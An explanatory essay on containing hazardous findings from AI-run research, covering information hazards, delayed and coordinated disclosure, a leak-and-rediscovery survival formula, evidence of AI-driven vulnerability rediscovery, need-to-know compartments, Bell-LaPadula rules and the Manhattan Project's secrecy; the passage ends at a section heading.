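# Containing hazardous AI-generated research findings through compartmentalization and delayed disclosure

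## Why a published finding cannot be recalled, and what containment can achieve

A hazardous finding is a research result that would help someone who learned it cause serious harm, such as a method for breaking a widely used cipher or a way to make a pathogen more dangerous. Containment means keeping the finding among a limited set of people and systems for a limited time. Governments, security researchers and biologists have done this for decades by dividing secrets into compartments, classifying them, delaying or redacting publication, reporting flaws privately to whoever can fix them, and giving access only to vetted people.

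AI systems now produce findings of this kind too. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they would not publish their methods. The older measures were developed for human researchers. It is unclear how much of each still works in AI-run research, where AI systems choose and carry out most of the steps under human supervision.

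All of these measures face the same difficulty, because deleting files does not erase what people remember. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, encountered this problem after Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked it to give a talk on how its technology could be misused. The company had a program that proposes new molecules and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, its staff made the program reward toxicity instead. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program generated 40,000 candidates that met their threshold in less than six hours, including known nerve agents and new structures that the software predicted to be more toxic. Nobody made any of these molecules, as King's College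 London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out. The experiment produced only files, which the company could have deleted along with its model, code and data. But Urbina and colleagues recognised that this would achieve little because "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for this problem. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his classifications sorts these hazards by what passes from one person to another, and three of its categories matter most for research.

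A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, an idea from which a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible is enough to start a rival working on it. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the most effective one, so anyone who announces which is most worrying shortens the search. Bostrom notes that officials who talk constantly about defending against viruses may signal that viruses are a good place to look.

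Redaction removes data but does much less about the other two hazards, the idea itself and the attention it draws. The toxic-molecule paper shows this well because so many people helped redact it. The authors held back details of their method, which only the peer reviewers could see. In slides from a later talk, Ekins, the company's chief executive, recounts that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more from what the authors had already censored themselves. Publication took five months. The redactions protected the recipe, but the idea was published intact and attracted attention. Ekins lists contacts with the White House, the FBI and the international body that polices the chemical weapons ban, as well as coverage by outlets including the *Financial Times* and the BBC.

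The value of the redaction depends on where the danger lay. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, argues that the danger was how easily the company redirected its model, whether or not the particular molecules would have worked. If so, the editors redacted the less dangerous part. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that there was no idea left to hide, because almost anyone who had done computational drug design already knew that a model built to avoid toxicity could be made to select for it. He also doubted that attackers would gain much, since such models cannot reliably judge whether a molecule is practical to make, and the chemical weapons of the last century are lethal enough. He objected to the publicity because he expected it to bring regulation that would burden honest chemists without stopping determined adversaries.

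His point about the idea is strong for specialists. But an attention hazard by definition concerns things that somebody already knows, and newspapers also reach non-specialists. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Publication helps these people most. A finding that is trivial to experts can still be new to people in this group, though whether it helps them depends on how much more work is needed to use it.

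Concealing a finding can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it will infer that the hidden information is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, in his judgement a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Researchers who study AI misuse face a similar choice between concealment and disclosure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with little biological training perform at or above expert level on certain computer-based tasks. The paper calls this result a potential attention hazard but still discloses it, in aggregate and without operational detail, arguing that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to design controls.

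Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar trade in their announcement. They gave no method and named no algorithm, but they disclosed that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, and that the newest American standards do not share them. A rival laboratory now knows that a search of this kind can succeed, and roughly where not to look. The companies accepted that risk while urging everyone to replace the affected ciphers quickly, a trade that makes sense only if replacements exist.

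### What delay can buy

No one should plan on a secret lasting forever, given leaks and rediscovery (a second party reaching the same finding independently). Containment is therefore mostly a way to gain time, and what that time is useful for varies greatly between findings. The key measure is remediation time, the time defenders need to remove the weakness that a finding exposes. Shevlane and Dafoe compare fields by whether an effective defence exists and how hard it is to spread. They did not set out to measure delay, but these criteria sort findings well for this purpose.

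Software flaws are the easy case because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks. Many machines then install it automatically, and a fix to a website can take effect at once. A software flaw therefore needs to stay secret only for days or months, after which knowing about it is much less useful to an attacker.

A widely used cipher takes years to replace, even when a replacement exists. Post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers, is already available, but installing it everywhere is slow. An American executive order of 2026 brought the deadline for federal systems forward from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Britain's cybersecurity agency asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition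 to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that some devices carry cryptographic keys in hardware that owners may be unable to update after purchase. In that case, the equipment has to be replaced. Mechanical locks pose the same problem. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and he said there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Delay also does not protect messages that have already been intercepted, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are storing encrypted traffic now in the hope of reading it later.

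Some dangers can never be completely fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of viruses that resist vaccination, such as HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. They also ask whether anyone should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publication would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but hardly helped them protect their own, since a centrifuge design is no help in building a bunker. Delay is still worthwhile in such cases because it gives years without an attack and time for partial protections, such as treatments or controls on materials. But the secret never becomes safe to release, so the people guarding it have to keep it indefinitely. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI systems able to generate new knowledge rapidly make the spread of dangerous information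 potentially irreversible. That matters most for findings whose dangers have no complete fix.

Some findings need no delay. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in production, so defenders had nothing to repair before publication.

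Delay helps most when a remedy exists and people are already applying it. Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 hospitals, and technicians repair 100 of them a week. If the secret gets out after two weeks, 800 hospitals are still vulnerable. If it gets out after eight weeks, only 200 are. But if nobody is repairing anything, all 1,000 are vulnerable on either date, and the extra six weeks of secrecy postpone the attacks without giving lasting protection. The extra secrecy may even do harm, because a hospital that knew of the flaw might have disconnected the affected machines.

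Repair makes secrecy harder because someone has to tell the technicians something, though how much they need to know varies. The owner of a computer network can replace an old cipher without learning what is wrong with it, so a public call to migrate need not reveal the method of attack. A software patch reveals more, because anyone who compares the program before and after can see what changed. The secret is then least secure during the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation.

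### From an AI system's output to the public

A finding from AI-run research usually exists before any person knows about it. A model writes it as text or code, which is stored in the run's logs and often in other copies the AI system leaves behind. The laboratory applies compartmentalization at this first stage by assigning the run and its logs to a named compartment with a list of people allowed access. Under the need-to-know rule, each person sees only what their own task requires, whatever their clearance.

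An internal reviewer then has to recognise the result as hazardous and decide whom to tell next. Laboratories have few established practices for this step. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research and a set procedure for judging information hazards.

The reviewer will often need outside help to tell whether the finding is correct. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic published separate work on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Members of a newly formed group of cryptographers assessed it, and those who spoke to *Fortune* judged it very far from a practical attack. At this stage, structured access lets vetted outsiders use or query a restricted result or model without anyone releasing it.

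The finding then goes to those who can act on it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can repair it, and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Classification applies once a government takes the finding into its own system of secrets, and makes unauthorised disclosure punishable by law. The last control before the finding reaches the public is delayed or redacted publication, often through an embargo, an agreement among those who know the finding not to publish before a set date.

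Real cases do not follow this order. Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The toxic-molecule result went first to a Swiss government laboratory and then to a journal, and the American agencies on Ekins's list took an interest starting in the month it was published. The authors had spent five months carefully cutting the paper, but Ekins says it was released by accident before anyone had told them, so nobody on their side controlled the date.

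### Three questions for every measure

To judge each of the five measures, we need to know whether the secret held, whether anyone used the time it gained, and what was lost because of the secrecy.

A secret has held if it lasts until the problem it concerns is fixed. Six months is ample for most software flaws but far too short for a cipher. Rediscovery counts against a containment measure as much as a leak does, even if everyone who was told kept quiet. The historical evidence probably overrepresents failures, since secrets that held perfectly tend to leave no public trace.

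Whether people use the delay to make repairs is easier to observe, because repairs leave records. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought forward the replacement of their own ciphers from several years out to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, and outsiders will be able to ask whether they did it. Keeping a finding secret for a year protects almost no one if nobody repairs anything in that time.

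The harms of restricting access are harder to see and fall largely on people who are denied it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that excessive secrecy can obstruct international cooperation, preparation for epidemics and independent safety research, and recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than on whole fields. Tomašev and colleagues concede to advocates of openness that restricted access concentrates power. It also makes results harder for outsiders to verify, and verification is already rare. In a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim.

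Secrecy can also weaken the evidence needed to decide what to keep secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who measure how much AI helps with biological or chemical weapons risk breaking national security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless substitute tasks. Much of the relevant data is also classified. The report lists the resulting gap in evidence as one reason the size of the danger remains so uncertain.

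## How long a finding stays secret: leaks and independent rediscovery

Telling fewer people about a finding reduces the risk of a leak but not of independent rediscovery, so a laboratory needs a rough estimate of which is more likely. It can compare the two with a short formula.

Suppose that N people know the finding and that each of them leaks at a rate of l per year. When l is small, it is close to the chance that a given person leaks within a year. Let r be the yearly rate at which anybody outside the group makes the same discovery. On any one day, the chance of losing the secret is about (N × l + r) / 365. The secret survives a longer period only if it survives every day of it, and multiplying the daily chances of survival together gives, almost exactly,

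S(T) = exp(−(N × l + r) × T)

where S(T) is the chance that the secret is still intact after T years.

The formula assumes that both rates are constant, so a secret that has lasted five years is no safer than a new one. It also assumes that leaks and discoveries happen independently, so one person's leak doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Finally, it assumes that everyone in the group is equally likely to talk and that a single leak or rediscovery ends the secret. These assumptions are not quite true, but the formula still shows which quantities matter. The numbers below are illustrative and all use a leak rate of 0.01.

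| People informed (N) | Rediscoveries per year (r) | Time (T) | Chance that the secret survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 3 months | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 3 years | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 3 years | 0.62 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 months | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 months | 0.22 |
| 50 | 6 | 1 week | 0.88 |

Compartments reduce only the first term, N × l. When rediscovery is rare, this helps a lot. Cutting the group from 50 people to 10 raises the chance of keeping a secret for three years from 0.19 to 0.62. When r is 6, meaning that an outsider makes the same finding after two months on average, the same cut barely matters. Even if nobody could leak the secret, the chance of keeping it for three months would be only 0.22. Shortening T reduces the risk from both leaks and rediscovery, which is why a secret is much more likely to last until a fix if the fix takes only a week. The people who hold a secret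 can do little to lower r, but they can easily raise it by hinting at where to look.

### Leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure the leak rate to show that a vast hoax, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed hidden. He used nearly the same formula, but without rediscovery. He estimated the rate from three secrets that had come to light: PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and a scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI.

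Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. From that assumption, the number of people involved and the number of years, he calculated a leak rate. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gives about 4 leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives almost the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 per million, about 60 times as many.

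These rates depend heavily on the headcounts, which are guesses. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts to be generous to the conspirators and still show that they would fail. His lowest rate implies that 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure. By the same formula, his highest rate reduces that limit to about 21 people.

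The leak rate of 0.01 in the table is between 40 and 2,400 times higher than his estimates. With his rates, a secret shared by 50 people would have a chance of between 0.81 and 0.83 of lasting three years, instead of 0.19, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from rediscovery. Adopting his figures for a small group of experts would be a mistake, though. All three of his cases are secrets that failed, which may make the rate too high, as he acknowledges, while the inflated headcounts make it too low. He thinks the headcount error is probably larger, but three cases are too few to settle that for a laboratory team.

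The reasons for leaking also differ. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst exposed what they saw as wrongdoing by their own institutions. A cryptographer who keeps a flaw secret until others can repair it has less wrongdoing to expose, but she may want to warn friends who run vulnerable servers, or to get credit before a rival publishes. Grimes also counted only public exposure, whereas a hazardous finding stops being secret as soon as one spy copies it, and that leak might never become known. A spy could break into a shared server without any of the 50 people talking, so shortening the list would not reduce the danger proportionally.

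The size of the group is rarely constant either. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced his equation with one that adds up the risk of a leak over time as the group grows or shrinks. In the formula above, this means replacing N × T with the number of person-years the secret has been held. Suppose ten people know of a flaw for nine months, then 200 know for three months while they prepare a repair. The last three months account for 50 of the 57.5 person-years, and so for 87% of the expected leaks.

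A leak in October 2026 followed this pattern. Researchers had used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and many organisations were preparing for the release of the fixes. Two days before the planned date, people began to post about the flaws, including a self-employed consultant with no connection to the organisations involved. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports him saying that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same. The information had travelled at least two steps beyond anyone who knew about the embargo. N in the formula is the number of people who actually know, and whoever keeps the official list may not know how large it is.

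### Measuring rediscovery

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with three or more. Lists like these cannot be used to estimate r, because they leave out everything that only one person discovered. Merton suspected that the true number of repeats was much higher. Scientists usually drop a project when they learn that someone else has published the result first, so the discoveries they were about to make are never counted.

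Software offers better data, since companies record who reported each flaw and when. Two studies from 2017 reached very different answers.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. They took a private stock of 207, spanning 14 years, and checked which ones other people had since made public. Only about 127 had dates reliable enough to show how long this took. The news site CyberScoop reports that the share made public was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. These shares correspond to constant yearly rates of roughly 0.035, 0.06 and 0.04, so the formula fits the RAND figures fairly well.

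But *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others independently discovered and disclosed. Hanno Böck, who writes about computer security, objected that the study could not support a claim about discovery in general, because nobody knows what other private parties had found. He is right. The RAND figure would be the same even if a foreign intelligence service had found half of the flaws and kept quiet, so 5.7% a year is a minimum rate of rediscovery for the flaws in the study.

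*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied a much larger sample of 2,679 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaws were mostly serious, and the data came mostly from public records. The paper counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version had higher figures for the browsers because it included repeat reports from Google's automated testing system and from the same person, which the revised version removed.

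The lowest figure, 3.5% for OpenSSL, comes from two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the records behind it are poor. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the count omits the best-known rediscovery in the field.

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the flaws they sampled. RAND's stock resembled what an intelligence agency might keep for its own use, and about 60% of it affected closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's. The Harvard sample came from open-source programs that many people search at once, often for a reward. The studies also counted rediscovery differently. Harvard counted a second report from anyone, including the software's maker, while RAND counted a flaw only if it turned up in public. The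 Harvard figures suit a flaw in a popular product that hundreds of people are examining. RAND's are probably closer for a result that took rare skill to reach, though they are a minimum.

The Harvard data also contradict the assumption of a constant rate. Within a year of the first report, other people had found 10.2% of the Chrome flaws. At a constant rate, they would have found about 0.9% in the first month, but they found 6.9%. For Android flaws, the first-month figure was 13.9%, against an expected 2%. The likely reason is that several people find the easy flaws almost at once, leaving the hard ones. If so, a secret that has survived its first few months is safer than the formula implies. However, the drop in rediscoveries after the first month may be partly an illusion, for the reason Merton gave. Once a fix is public, nobody gains by reporting the flaw again, so later rediscoveries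 go unrecorded.

A finding can stay secret after a second person discovers it. If an honest researcher reports the same flaw and agrees to wait before publishing, the group that knows about it has grown by only one person. The Harvard team counted these cases because they show that other people were able to make the same discovery, and a criminal who made it would not have reported it.

### Two secrets from cryptography

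In two well-documented cases in cryptography, an institution kept a discovery secret until outsiders made the same discovery independently, which took a few years in one case and about fifteen in the other.

Before the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by courier. Public-key encryption removes that need, because anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ published none of this work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a method equivalent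 to Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced the RSA cipher, which is essentially Cocks's method.

GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until 1997. It was very good at preventing leaks, but researchers elsewhere worked out the same mathematics within two to six years of each step. Sharing the work with fewer people inside GCHQ would not have delayed them.

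The other discovery was differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. The attacker compares pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how their encrypted versions differ, which can reveal parts of the key. IBM researchers knew the method by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard (DES), and they made the cipher resistant to it. The NSA, which by later accounts already knew the method, asked IBM to keep it secret because it worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, in Israel, published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith of the IBM team described the earlier discovery in print in 1994.

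If those accounts are right, IBM found the method independently after the NSA did, and the NSA kept it secret by bringing IBM into the group that knew. The NSA could do this because IBM was a single American company working with the agency on a federal standard. It had no such influence over academics abroad. Because of the secrecy, the designers of FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, did not know they had to defend against the method, and FEAL proved badly vulnerable to it.

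The number of people looking may explain the difference. Computer networks were spreading in the 1970s, and the problem of sharing keys was plain to anyone who thought about securing them. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, was working on it in 1974, independently of Diffie and Hellman. By contrast, few people outside government studied how to break modern ciphers, and those who did had little published work to build on. A shortage of clues explains the delay less well, because DES was public from the mid-1970s, including the tables that IBM had chosen to defeat the attack, and critics openly wondered why the designers would not explain them.

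Luck could also account for much of the difference. If r were 0.1 in both cases, the chance of a rediscovery within four years would be 33% and the chance of none for 16 years would be 20%, so neither outcome would be surprising. The two cases show that a secret can fail without a leak, but they provide little evidence of what r was in either one.

### When many people search with the same AI tools

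The 2017 studies cover a period when finding a serious flaw usually took an expert weeks or months. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, points out that private reporting with a 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that discoveries are rare. At RAND's rate, a flaw has a better than 99% chance of going 90 days without being publicly rediscovered. If r were 6, the chance would be 23%.

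Some of the clearest reports of a change come from the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, the developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day, most of them correct. He added that every day two people reported the same bug, which had never happened before. Later that month, a senior maintainer, Greg KH (2026), said in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same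 tools". According to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), he told contributors that if they had found a bug with AI, somebody else probably had too. The kernel's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with AI as already public.

These accounts come from people who see the reports arrive, and they agree with one another. But none of them includes the share of bugs that are found twice, so they cannot be used to estimate r. The formula also assumes that people find flaws independently, which is not true of people who run the same model on the same code. Once one of them has found a flaw, another is much more likely to find that flaw than an average one.

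Two benchmarks from companies that sell security tools measure this more directly. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could rediscover 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had found. Each model examined the code four times, with and without a prepared briefing. A rediscovery counted only if the model identified the same faulty code, cause, method of attack and consequence. The best model found 65 of the 95, and all ten together found 85. With the briefing, there were 21 flaws that every model found and 11 that no model found.

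The models had a large advantage, because the researchers told them which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code. The flaws were also public by then, so some models' training data may have included them. The test was therefore closer to the situation of a rival who has heard which component is affected, and the results suggest that for many flaws such a hint reveals most of what the rival needs. They do not show how often an AI system searching a whole program would find the same flaw. Even with the hint, difficulty varied a great deal. The median model found only 31% of the flaws in programs written in C, the language of most of the Linux kernel.

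Repeated runs of one model overlap too, though how much depends on the code. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test on small JavaScript programs, 85% of the known flaws a model found appeared in all five of its identical runs. Simecek and colleagues used real software and found less consistency. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed that flaw in at least one of four passes. They also found that spreading the same number of passes across different models uncovered slightly more flaws than repeating the strongest model. A flaw that one laboratory's model misses may therefore be easy for another laboratory's model to find.

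The number of people searching has also grown. Lbath and colleagues report that public vulnerability records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and that 70% of the credits went to people who had never been credited before. Falling AI costs will probably push r higher. Even the most advanced laboratories cannot assume that only they have a finding, as the separate cryptographic findings at Anthropic and OpenAI show.

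Lbath and colleagues say that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, but there may have been fewer than three independent discoveries. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) names the finders as OpenAI and two security firms, Calif and Wiz. Calif was using OpenAI's tools in a programme the two companies ran together, and the article credits Wiz with an additional flaw.

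All of this evidence concerns people who report what they find. Attackers do not, so their rate of rediscovery has to be inferred from their attacks. If they were finding secret flaws much more often than before, more attacks should begin before disclosure. Lbath and colleagues studied entries on the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Each year from 2022 to mid-2026, 24% to 30% of those entries were on the list by the day the flaw's public record appeared, with no upward trend. Attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or the list may not capture it when they do.

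Even when an attack is known to have preceded disclosure, it can be hard to tell whether the finding leaked or was rediscovered independently. Amazon detected attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before their disclosure and said it was unclear how the attackers had learned of them, according to Mint's *PHP2Shell vulnerability*. Either explanation is plausible, because the embargo was leaking and several teams had shown that AI could find the flaws. Without knowing which is right, the organisers cannot tell whether a shorter list of recipients would have helped.

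## Need-to-know compartments

Organisations limit who knows a secret by putting it in a compartment with its own access list. Governments use compartments for secrets they do not want every cleared official to see, and some AI companies now use them for their research.

Compartments also limit how much a leak reveals. Suppose 120 people work on a hazardous finding and each leaks at a rate of 0.01 a year, as in the earlier table. If all 120 know the whole finding, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.30, ignoring rediscovery. If 100 of them each know only a harmless fragment, only the other 20 can leak the whole finding, and the chance rises to 0.82. This works only if the research divides into harmless fragments, and the 20 still have to be trustworthy.

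### Getting on and off the list

The first step in getting access to American government secrets is a security clearance. Investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and an agency then decides whether to trust that person with secrets up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. More than a million people hold Top Secret clearances, so clearance alone does little to contain a finding.

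The next step is the need-to-know decision, in which whoever controls the information decides whether the person needs it for a particular task. In principle, rank doesn't matter, so a general with no part in the work should be refused access to papers that the clerk who files them may have to see.

A security officer then adds the person to the access list and "reads them in" by explaining what the compartment covers, telling them its codeword and having them sign a secrecy agreement for that compartment alone. The codeword is usually meaningless, so anyone who overhears it learns nothing about the subject.

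People in the compartment work in separate rooms and on separate networks. They leave their phones outside, and their computers have no connection to the internet. Logs record who enters, which files they open and what they print, but they help only if somebody reads them.

When a person's task ends, the officer takes their name off the list, cancels their badge and passwords, collects their documents and reminds them that they must still keep the secret. This stops them from learning anything new, but they still know what they learned before.

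### The Bell-LaPadula rules

By the early 1970s, the American military wanted people with different clearances to share the same computer, so the machine had to enforce the restrictions. Bell and LaPadula, of the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, described the problem mathematically in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973).

In their model, every user and every file has a label with two parts: a level L, such as Secret, and a set of categories C, which here are compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories:

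(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

Two rules follow:

- **No read up:** a user may read a file only if the user's label dominates the file's label.
- **No write down:** a user may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the user's label.

Bell and LaPadula added the second rule a little later, when they began to treat reading and writing separately. A malicious program that a user runs by mistake has all her access rights, and this rule stops it from copying a secret file into a public folder. It can't stop the user herself from repeating a secret aloud. The full model also includes a table of individual permissions, so a user with a high enough label still needs permission for the particular file.

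Suppose Ruth studies a weakness in a cipher in a compartment called LANTERN, and Daniel studies a dangerous result about a pathogen in a compartment called ORCHARD. Both have Top Secret clearance and individual permission for every file below, so only the labels determine what each can access.

| File | Label | Ruth (Top Secret, {LANTERN}) | Daniel (Top Secret, {ORCHARD}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the cipher | (Top Secret, {LANTERN}) | Read and write | No access |
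| Pathogen results | (Top Secret, {ORCHARD}) | No access | Read and write |
| Staff handbook | (Secret, no categories) | Read only | Read only |
| Joint risk summary | (Top Secret, {LANTERN, ORCHARD}) | Write only | Write only |

Neither researcher's label dominates the other's, so neither can read the other's work. In the last row, both can add to a summary that neither can read. Real systems often forbid this because it lets people damage a file they cannot read.

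If Ruth needs one fact from ORCHARD, somebody with authority over both compartments has to write it down under a label she can read. The two rules do not govern this step, so the protection depends on who can change the labels. One critic pointed out in the 1980s that a system could obey both rules and still move every user and file to the lowest level whenever anyone asked for anything.

Information can also travel by other routes. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that such controls do not cover covert channels, which carry signals through something not meant for messages. For example, a program might keep a shared disk busy or idle in a pattern that another program can decode. Ruth could also tell Daniel about her work over lunch.

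### The Manhattan Project

The American programme to build the first atomic bomb used compartments on a huge scale. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and perhaps half a million over the whole war. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, later called compartments the heart of security, and his rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Most of them did not learn what they had been making until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

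Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where scientists could discuss one another's problems. Groves objected, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of engineering details from other sites and of production schedules, which Los Alamos badly needed.

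Edward Condon, a physicist and Oppenheimer's deputy, found the compartmentalization policy at Los Alamos too strict and resigned in April 1943, within weeks of the laboratory's opening. *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory's early administration, quotes his complaint that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied".

Workers talked despite the rules and what the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes as a massive propaganda campaign against "loose talk". Aftergood (2014), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, found more than 1,500 leak investigations recorded in a newly declassified volume of the project's official history. If the workforce averaged 100,000 over three years, that is 0.005 investigations per person-year, about 20 times the highest leak rate that Grimes calculated from his three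 exposed secrets.

The two rates measure different things, because Grimes counted only leaks that exposed the whole secret. Despite all those leaks, the American public did not learn of the bomb until August 1945. The most likely reason is that most of the people who talked knew too little to reveal much. American editors also helped keep the secret by following a wartime censor's request not to print anything about atomic energy.

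### Fuchs and Hall

The Soviet Union learned how the bomb worked anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos in August 1944. He worked on calculations for implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American, had arrived earlier that year at the age of 18 and worked on experiments for the same bomb. Both men were cleared to work there and needed to know about implosion to do their jobs, although the Americans had relied on British assurances about Fuchs.

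Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall spied independently, so Soviet officials could check one source against the other. Fuchs had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941, while Hall approached Soviet contacts during a visit to New York in October 1944. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He had also worked on uranium enrichment before he came to Los Alamos, so he had legitimately learned the secrets of two compartments.

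The open discussions at Los Alamos may have helped both spies, but Groves could not have hidden implosion from someone who was calculating how it worked. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), the head of the laboratory's classification office attributes the project's success to "a true classification culture". That culture may well explain why so little reached the newspapers, but it did not stop two committed spies who understood the rules.

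Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. They tested a close copy of the American design in August 1949. A uranium shortage limited how much time the stolen design could save. Soviet leaders also hid the intelligence from most of their own scientists, who had to work out results that their superiors already had.

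### What secrecy cost the project

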